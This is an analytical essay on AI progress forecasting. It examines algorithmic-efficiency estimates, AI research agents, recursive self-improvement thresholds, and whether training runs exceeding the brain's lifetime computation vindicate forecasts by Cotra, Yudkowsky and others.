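Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation it takes each year to reach a given level of performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects several estimates. In one, the computation needed for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, falls threefold a year. In two others, which cover all stages of training, it falls 3.5-fold and tenfold a year.

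These numbers differ partly because they measure different things. An estimate for pretraining, for example, leaves out methods that improve only the later stages of training. The estimates also depend on the size of the model. Gundlach and colleagues' work implies 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Recent estimates are especially uncertain because companies have disclosed little about the computing used for models released since 2024.

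The estimated rate of progress also depends on the target. The training time needed to match GPT-2's performance at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Rates based on catching up with a recent model could overstate how quickly the computing needed for discovery falls, because followers can copy what leaders discover.

Whatever the right rate is, it doesn't show what caused the progress. Researchers calculate it as the improvement that growth in training computing doesn't explain, so it can include better data as well as better designs. The inputs to research also all grew together. By Ho and Whitfill's figures, OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022 and its computing budget about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency has risen about threefold. If staff caused all of the progress, doubling the staff would multiply efficiency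 by about 2.5. If computing caused all of it, doubling the computing would multiply efficiency by 1.8. Both explanations are plausible, as is any mixture of the two.

Ho and Whitfill suggest giving randomly chosen researchers larger or smaller computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. The answers would be guesses, but informed ones, because these managers decide every week how to allocate chips.

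According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), new security rules in August 2026 limited where its staff could run Astra, one of its latest models. Over the following week, the computing allotted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved other models onto the freed chips quickly enough to make up for about 85% of the drop. These figures show that OpenAI's researchers had more experiments in mind than chips to run them on, since otherwise the freed chips would have sat idle. The figures don't measure how much those extra experiments were worth.

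### Hiring machines

AI systems that do research offer another test, because a laboratory can add them far faster than it can hire people. If a sudden increase in labour speeds up discovery, computing wasn't the only limit. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that build these systems, which have an interest in the answer.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides the work of building a leading model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research. To test engineering, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small network as much as possible. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. The task suits a machine well because the goal never changes and every attempt gets a score. Faster code reduces the computing time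 each trial needs, but it doesn't reduce the number of designs a laboratory must try.

The gains may also run out quickly. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) speed up the training of NanoGPT. Many people have competed to train this small language model as fast as possible. People needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. The agents found their first improvements for less, but stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Anthropic's starting code probably left more easy improvements to find than the NanoGPT code did.

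OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI calculated that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agents' time for every working day of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once.

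OpenAI also says that researchers who run experiments were each running more in August 2026 than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. This could be evidence that labour had been the limit, since the increase followed agents taking over the coding. Some of the extra experiments may also have come from having more chips, because the company notes that its computing has grown significantly since 2025. It thinks computing may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

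More agents help only with the jobs that agents can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of tasks that all have to get done, some of which only people can do. Better efficiency lets a laboratory run more agents on the same chips, while better abilities shrink the list of tasks reserved for people. If choosing what to try stays on that list, a million agents will carry out the trials very quickly and the search will still wait for a person to decide what comes next. At OpenAI, high-level planning still accounts for very little of what the agents write. (The model in that paper leaves out experiment compute, so it can't show which limit a laboratory would reach first.)

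### What agents did with an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can do the part of research that has no fixed score. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 for using the model, and further credit for chips. The researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

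The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both papers. The agents proposed directions much like the human researchers', but tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats to their existing findings. Both finished with hours to spare and more than half of the model budget unspent.

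More computing would hardly have helped the agents, because they didn't use what they had. They lacked the judgment to tell an idea that had failed from one they hadn't tested properly. A human team with the same weakness would raise N without learning much from the extra trials, and would throw away good designs after trials too small to be fair. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent failed in nearly all the same ways.

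### Whether the loop feeds itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how much AI would have to help AI research for progress to keep speeding up without more people or chips. It measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In its rough calculation, research staff and chips have both been tripling each year, and algorithmic efficiency has tripled along with them. A threefold gain in efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score. For progress to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort on their own, so each point would have to raise it by about 15%.

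Tom Cunningham and his coauthors used a survey of Anthropic's staff to estimate how far off this is. The staff said that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out at 9% for each of the 16 points that Anthropic's models had gained since early 2025, short of the threshold. Cunningham and his coauthors think the fourfold figure is probably too high. Technical workers in a METR survey put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling works out at just over 4% per point.

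The comparison depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. But the 9% treats a gain in people's productivity as an equal gain in research as a whole. If labour has a weight of only one third, making staff four times as productive speeds up research by a factor of about 1.6, or 3% per point, which is below either threshold. So the answer, like everything else here, depends on how much research relies on experiments, which is unknown.

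Automated researchers also use computing power. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A laboratory that runs fewer experiments by having AI researchers think more may therefore save less computing than it expects. If each artificial researcher used as much computing power as a brain, a staff of 1,000 would need nearly three times the computing power it takes to fit a thirty-year education into a month.

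## What happened when training runs passed the brain's lifetime total

If human-level AI required only a computer as fast as the brain, it should have appeared soon after such computers became affordable. If researchers must train a thousand designs for a full lifetime each, it should appear only after some laboratory can afford a thousand lifetimes of computation. On low estimates of the brain's speed, computing has already passed both thresholds, so the history of AI is a partial test of these two predictions.

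### Three dates for three brain rates

In the table, an affordable machine costs less than about $50,000. The last column gives the first year in which one laboratory had enough research and development computing for 1,000 lifetimes, assuming realistic utilisation.

| Brain rate (b) | Lifetime total | Affordable machine matches the brain rate | One training run reaches the lifetime total | A laboratory's research computing reaches 1,000 lifetimes a year |
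|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^22 FLOP | By 2015 | 2017 (AlphaGo Master) | 2021 or 2022 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 FLOP | 2022 | By 2022 (PaLM) | 2024 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^26 FLOP | Not by October 2026 | February 2025 (Grok-3) | About 2028, if growth continues |

In 2015, two graphics cards costing about $1,000 each had a combined peak speed of more than 10^13 FLOP/s. At the 2015 essay's lower figure of 10^12 FLOP/s per chip, reaching 10^13 would take ten chips. One H100, which went on sale in 2022 for roughly $30,000, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so matching a brain rate of 10^17 FLOP/s takes a hundred H100s, or about $3 million.

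Training runs probably first reached 10^22 FLOP in 2017, with DeepMind's Go programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI lists these two as the first models to use more than 10^23 FLOP, over ten times as much as any earlier model. Google's PaLM used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data is Grok-3, from Elon Musk's xAI.

The dates in the last column are the roughest. The $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D computing in 2024 would have bought about 2,300 lifetimes at the central estimate, and the company had about a quarter as much computing the year before. If the brain runs at 10^13 FLOP per second, a thousand lifetimes come to 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI used twice that to train GPT-4 alone, which it finished doing in 2022. At 10^17 FLOP per second, OpenAI's R&D computing in 2025 came to only about 35 lifetimes.

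AI systems had very different abilities at these dates. In 2015, image classifiers matched people on a standard set of photographs, though they relied on fragile cues and made simple mistakes. AlphaGo Master beat the world's best Go player in 2017 but could only play Go. In 2022, PaLM could explain jokes and solve many school arithmetic problems, but it could not have done a person's job. By July 2024, METR found that the best models could do software and research tasks that take a skilled person about half an hour. When Grok-3 appeared, leading models had begun to reason at length before answering and did well at competition mathematics.

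If the brain rate is 10^13, a brain-sized machine has been affordable for at least eleven years without producing human-level AI. If it is 10^15, the delay so far is four years, and if it is 10^17, there is little delay to explain yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, recalls that Moravec used the figure of 10^13 and in 1988 expected strong AI in about 2010. If that figure is right, the need for trial and error is one explanation for the long delay.

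The thousand-lifetime dates are a weaker test of the strong claim than they seem, because OpenAI spent most of the money improving one family of designs.

### How much computation actual models used

By 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it thought had used at least 10^25 FLOP in training. They came from a dozen developers. The table converts the training totals of some well-known models into human lifetimes of brain computation.

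| Model | Year | Training FLOP | Lifetimes at b = 10^13 | Lifetimes at b = 10^15 | Lifetimes at b = 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 250 | 2.5 | 0.025 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2,100 | 21 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 6,400 | 64 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 15,000 | 150 | 1.5 |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 46,000 | 460 | 4.6 |
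| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 50,000 | 500 | 5 |

As of July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. It used half of the 10^27 FLOP that one education takes if e is 1,000. The computation in leading training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace a run could have reached 10^27 FLOP around the end of 2025. But there seem to be no published estimates for the leading closed models of 2026, such as OpenAI's Astra, and nobody outside the companies can check.

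Some of the totals are close to guesses. Epoch AI calls its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative. Its figure for GPT-4.5 looks too low, because its estimates of the chips and days involved imply nearly 2 × 10^26 FLOP, about three times as much. If developers disclose too little, Epoch AI often estimates the total from the model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose totals it knew, the average error was a factor of 2.2.

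Those inferred totals cannot be used to test whether ability depends on computation, because they were calculated by assuming that it does. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok-3 are better evidence because they come from the hardware and the training time, and in Grok-3's case also from the company's statements.

The largest runs haven't always produced the best models. According to Epoch AI, most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much training computation as GPT-4 had. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than most of these models, though less than Grok-3, and didn't clearly beat them. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that xAI's Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model but wasn't markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people suspected that xAI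 lacked its rivals' latest methods.

Methods also changed the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of its four measures of ability, and that separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit the data best. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Computation also grew in those years, but a forecaster who watched only the size of training runs would have missed the speedup.

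### A forecast from training computation alone

In 2022, the author of the 2015 essay on the brain as a learning machine proposed that one number explains most of the differences in ability between learners, whether they are animals or programs. It is the total computation in training:

P = C × T

C is the number of operations in each step of learning, and T is the number of steps. A honey bee, for example, has about 10^9 synapses and takes about 10^6 seconds to mature. If each synapse can act 100 times a second, the total is 10^17 operations.

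He compared eight brains or parts of brains with nine artificial networks. The table shows ten of the seventeen.

| Learner | Operations in training | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^11 | Live as a roundworm |
| DQN | 4 × 10^15 | Play Atari games |
| Honey bee | 10^17 | Navigate and forage |
| AlexNet | 5 × 10^17 | Classify photographs |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 | Hunt, play and explore |
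| Raven | 2 × 10^22 | Use tools and plan |
| VPT | 5 × 10^22 | Play Minecraft |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | Many language tasks |
| Human language areas | 10^24 | Use language |
| Whole human brain | 10^25 | Everything people do |

His lifetime total for the human brain was ten times the central estimate because he assumed the brain runs at 10^16 FLOP/s. He extrapolated the growth of training runs and expected AI to be about as capable as a raven between 2016 and 2024 and as a human between 2026 and 2032. After allowing for ways the forecast might fail, he gave a 75% chance of human-level AI by 2032.

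He didn't think enlarging existing programs would be enough. He thought new algorithms might be necessary, but he expected researchers to find them once they had the machines to test them. "Ideas are cheap, hardware is not," he wrote. He compared AI research to writing software when every full test of a program takes months.

His forecast therefore depends on many teams having routine access to brain-scale training, rather than on one team completing one run. He put most of the probability between when the first projects reach the brain's total and when most large projects have passed it. This is a version of the argument from trial and error. If a hundred teams each complete three brain-sized runs, the field has made 300 full-length trials.

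By his measure, that period had started by 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. A dozen developers had reached 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, so the routine access he had in mind is arriving roughly on schedule.

He later made a bolder prediction in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, written when GPT-4 was probably the largest network yet trained. He put the brain's total at 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP and predicted that human-level AI would need about as much training computation as GPT-4. Later training runs used more than twenty times as much computation as GPT-4's but did not produce human-level AI.

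He had already answered that memory traffic matters as well as arithmetic. He estimated that a brain moves 10^23 to 10^25 bytes in and out of memory while it grows up, and that a graphics chip does 100 to 1,000 operations for every byte it moves. On those figures, GPT-4's training moved at most about 2 × 10^23 bytes, near the bottom of the brain's range, and Grok 4's training moved between 5 × 10^23 and 5 × 10^24, well within it. The answer is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the idea that one number explains nearly everything, and it won't work as a defense of the prediction for much longer.

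### A hand-picked sample

The author says he chose the seventeen learners semi-randomly, by their rough impact, before calculating anything. He also says that hundreds more would give the same result. Nobody has checked this by listing all the candidates and then drawing from the list.

The totals span fourteen orders of magnitude, so almost any sensible measure of size will rank worms below cats and cats below people. Forecasting the date of human-level AI requires far more precision. An error of a factor of 100 would hardly change the ranking, but it would move the forecast date by about three years if computation grows fivefold a year, and by much longer if growth slows.

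Comparing animals with programs is harder still. AlphaGo's total falls between those of a lizard and a cat, but it plays Go, which neither animal can do, and lacks basic animal skills such as finding food. The author considers VPT roughly comparable to a cat, but admits that this is debatable. The newer networks in the list had better designs as well as more computation, so we can't tell which of the two made them more capable.

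One of his examples, the long-finned pilot whale, fits badly. It has about 3.7 × 10^10 neurons in its cortex, compared with 1.5 × 10^10 in a human's, and matures about 50% faster. If each neuron does as much computation as a human's, the whale's training total is about 1.6 times a person's. He explains the whale's lesser achievements by saying that the open ocean offers few chances to use tools and that human language lets people learn from their ancestors. Those explanations are plausible, but they concern what a learner experiences rather than how much it computes.

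He also lists the computers that maintained the cryptocurrency Ethereum. From 2018 to 2022, they did the equivalent of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 5,000 times his estimate for a human brain, without learning anything. His rule applies only to learners with good designs. That condition matters here because the purpose of the search is to find a good design.

### How Cotra's forecast turned out

Cotra's 2020 report combined its biological estimates with forecasts of how much computation developers could afford. According to *Biological Anchors*, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

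In 2026, Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, using John Crox's comparison of Epoch AI's data with the assumptions in Cotra's model and Davidson's later version of it. The main quantity is effective compute, which treats doubling the efficiency of training as equal to doubling the computation. Each year, raw computation in the largest runs grew about 3.6-fold and algorithms became about 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold. Alexander says Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year.

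Over five years, the growth Cotra forecast, 3.6 times a year, would multiply effective compute by about 600, while the actual rate of 10.7 times a year would multiply it by 140,000. Cotra expected efficiency to improve by only 30% a year, but it tripled each year. That error accounts for about three quarters of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude.

Cotra got the 30% mainly from research on image classifiers. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. She thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower, because researchers couldn't measure and improve it directly, so she assumed a halving every two to three years. She warned that she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

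The expected growth of 3.6 may itself be wrong, since the article gives the same number for the actual growth in raw computing. In her long-run assumptions, as Epoch AI summarises them, spending doubles every two years, while the price of computing and the computation needed each halve about every two and a half years. Together these give

2^(1/2) × 2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2.5) = 2.5

times as much effective compute each year. She expected spending to grow faster before 2025, which might account for the higher figure.

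The actual growth is uncertain too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of yearly efficiency gains, all about three- or fourfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, finds gains of 16- to 60-fold a year for models that match an ability others have already reached. Multiplied by the growth in raw computing, that would be 58- to 216-fold a year. This probably overstates progress on first discoveries, because it measures how quickly models catch up.

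Crox found that Davidson's model predicts human-level AI in 2030 when given Epoch AI's growth rates. Alexander takes this as a sign that Cotra's method was sound apart from one badly wrong input. He is right that correcting that input matters far more than most of the disputes about her biological estimates. But better growth rates only help predict when developers will have a given amount of effective compute, not whether that amount is enough for human-level AI.

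According to Epoch AI, Cotra first estimated from a human lifetime that transformative AI would take about 10^27 FLOP, then raised this to 10^28. One reason was that the lower figure implied a substantial chance that a training run the size of AlphaStar's would produce transformative AI, and it hadn't. Her estimates assume 2020 algorithms. If efficiency has tripled every year since then, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP in 2020, ten times her raised estimate. Grok 4's impact wasn't as profound as the industrial revolution's, so her decision to give the lifetime estimate only 5% of the weight looks sensible. Her estimates from scaling neural networks started at about 10^32 FLOP, a thousand times Grok 4's 2020 equivalent.

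### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks none of these biological totals is informative. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. We know how food powers neurons and how electricity powers chips, and the two processes are so different that comparing them is useless for a forecast. He thinks that if we knew equally well how brains and future AI systems use computation, comparing their computation would look just as useless.

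On his account, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first of these appears on a graph. The computing needed falls as knowledge grows, so at some point the computing available will exceed it, but we can't tell when from a measurement of the brain.

He also applied Cotra's assumption to the past. If the computation needed halves every two to three years, it fell only about 50-fold between 2006 and 2021. Someone with 50 times the computing should then have been able to match any AI system of 2021 using 2006 methods, which predate reliable training of networks with many layers. Likewise, someone using only pre-Transformer techniques should have matched GPT-2 with about twice its computation. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs with Transformers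 supports his doubts, since the gap was far more than twofold even in tiny models.

The comparison with electricity goes too far, though. Supplying a chip with more power doesn't make a program more capable, but more training computation has improved language models predictably over many orders of magnitude. A forecaster can therefore learn something from a training run's computation that he couldn't learn from its electricity bill. But the scaling laws don't identify the point on the curve where a model becomes as capable as a person, and Yudkowsky is right that the brain's total is a poor substitute for that point.

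He expected developers to reach human-level AI by a route that forecasters couldn't describe in advance, at least if it took until 2040. His example of a technique that could upset the calculations was mixture-of-experts, which divides a network into specialised parts, though he didn't really expect it to succeed. Leading models such as DeepSeek-V3 now use it. This fits his claim that methods needing less computing power keep appearing, but his doubts about mixture-of-experts show how hard it is to predict which methods will succeed, even for someone who expects them to appear.

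By 2026, Alexander saw no change of method large enough to break the trends, so he judged that Cotra had mostly been right to expect smooth, measurable progress. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would probably come before 2050, because researchers would look for a faster approach if the current one proved slow. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right about the date, though the fast progress came from the current approach.

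### A method nobody has found

The researcher who defends 10^14 FLOP/s argues instead, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), that large language models will never reach human-level AI and that some undiscovered method, closer to the brain's, will do so with very little computation. He guesses that one gaming graphics card will be enough, even for training, and that the whole process will take a thousandth of the computation language models used in 2022.

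A thousandth of PaLM's total is 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which would take an RTX 4090 almost a year at peak speed. At his brain rate of 10^14 FLOP per second, a lifetime comes to 10^23 FLOP. The method would need only a fortieth of that, so e would be about 0.025.

His main evidence is the human cortex. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and the genome that describes it is small, yet this one design has let people learn farming, computing and rocketry. Within hours, a person can get much better at operating an unfamiliar robot by remote control, without any change to the brain's design. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of how the units work, but no program based on one can do anything comparable. He concludes that an important learning method remains undiscovered.

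Nobody has found this simple idea, even though it would be worth so much. He accepts that such gaps are rare, but mentions wheels on suitcases, which could have appeared long before they did, and reasoning about cause and effect, which confused scientists for decades before Judea Pearl and others produced a simple framework. These examples show that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time, but they give little reason to think that this one exists or would take so little computing power to run.

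If he is right, the dates when training runs passed the lifetime total don't matter much, because hardware stopped being the obstacle years ago. AlphaGo Zero used more than 10^23 FLOP in 2017, at least forty times what he thinks a full education would take. OpenAI used about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP for R&D in 2025, enough for 1.4 million such educations. That one year of computing would also have covered the million full-length trials in the 2015 projection, if anyone had known which designs to try.

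This reverses the claim that ideas are easy to come by and hardware is expensive. He expects the important work to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish what they find. He thinks that once a new method does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take no more than about 30 person-years. Experience with language models suggests that engineers would need longer to turn a promising method into a reliable large system. He answers that a system that can learn any job for itself needs less engineering.

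### Learning from other people's lifetimes

A language model's training total also leaves out the thinking done by the people who wrote its training text. At the central estimate, the brains of the eight billion people now alive perform about 8 × 10^33 operations in thirty years, 16 million times the computation used to train Grok 4. Only a tiny part of that thought ends up in writing, but a model can learn from one sentence a conclusion that took the writer years to reach.

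VPT learned Minecraft largely by imitating 70,000 hours of human play, the equivalent of eight years without a break. The 2022 forecast concedes that this is "cheating" in a sense, because a raven in the same game wouldn't get that help. But it argues that developers can do the same when they build AI to take over human jobs. Since the recordings and text already exist, a laboratory doesn't have to spend computing power on the lifetimes of experience behind them.

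Children also rely on other people's discoveries, such as arithmetic and farming, so the brain's lifetime total leaves out the same kind of work done by earlier people. But Qwen3 got more of this help, because it read vastly more than any child hears. Its success with a given amount of computation therefore doesn't show that a learner with only a child's experience could succeed with as little.

The distinction matters most for work that nobody has written about. Models can do well by imitation in law, programming or medicine, where text covers most of what people do, but no existing text contains a scientist's next discovery. If models need far more computation to make new discoveries than to absorb old ones, estimates of e based on familiar tasks will be too low for work that requires discovery.

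### What AI could and couldn't do in 2026

METR measures how long tasks take skilled people and finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reports that this length doubled about every seven months for software tasks between 2019 and 2025, and suggests that growth in computing drove the increase. In 2026, Alexander said that AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds, were progressing through those that take hours, and were close to doing those that take a day.

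Task length that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3 times a year. If training computation grew fivefold a year over the same period and caused all of the improvement, each tenfold increase in computation made the tasks about 5.5 times as long. But algorithms also improved over that period. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that the better algorithms came from experiments that needed computing, but acknowledges that this is disputable.

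The systems are strong at the kind of work done in Anthropic's speed test in April 2026 and by OpenAI's research intern in September. Most adults couldn't do that work at all, so "less capable than a human" is a poor description of the systems as a whole.

They still struggled to manage long projects alone. The intern often needed human help with longer tasks, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues described in July couldn't produce an acceptable paper. In 2025, the defender of the undiscovered method had proposed a much harder test: write a business plan, found a company and reach a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help. He thought that year's systems were very far from passing it.

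The evidence up to October 2026 fits both slow progress towards human-level AI and the limits of one method, and which it is depends on what happens next. A supporter of the 2022 forecast can say that its period runs to 2032, that abilities have risen steeply as training runs passed the brain's lifetime total, and that the remaining failures will shrink as more teams train at that scale. Someone who thinks the right method is still undiscovered can say that runs using hundreds of times that total have still not produced the ability to work for years without supervision, which every adult has.

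Knowing when human-level AI arrived wouldn't be enough to settle the strong claim either. Suppose a language model trained in 2026 turned out to be as capable as a person in every respect. OpenAI's research computing in 2025 came to about 3,500 lifetimes at the central estimate. Adding the earlier years and the other four leading American laboratories, with the same rough corrections as before, gives about 16,000. Someone who believes that discovery takes thousands of times a brain's computation could cite that total. An opponent could divide it by the size of the final runs and get about 50 full-run equivalents, each equal to a few hundred lifetimes. They would agree on the amount of computation but disagree about whether it went into trying many designs or into using learners far less efficient than a brain.
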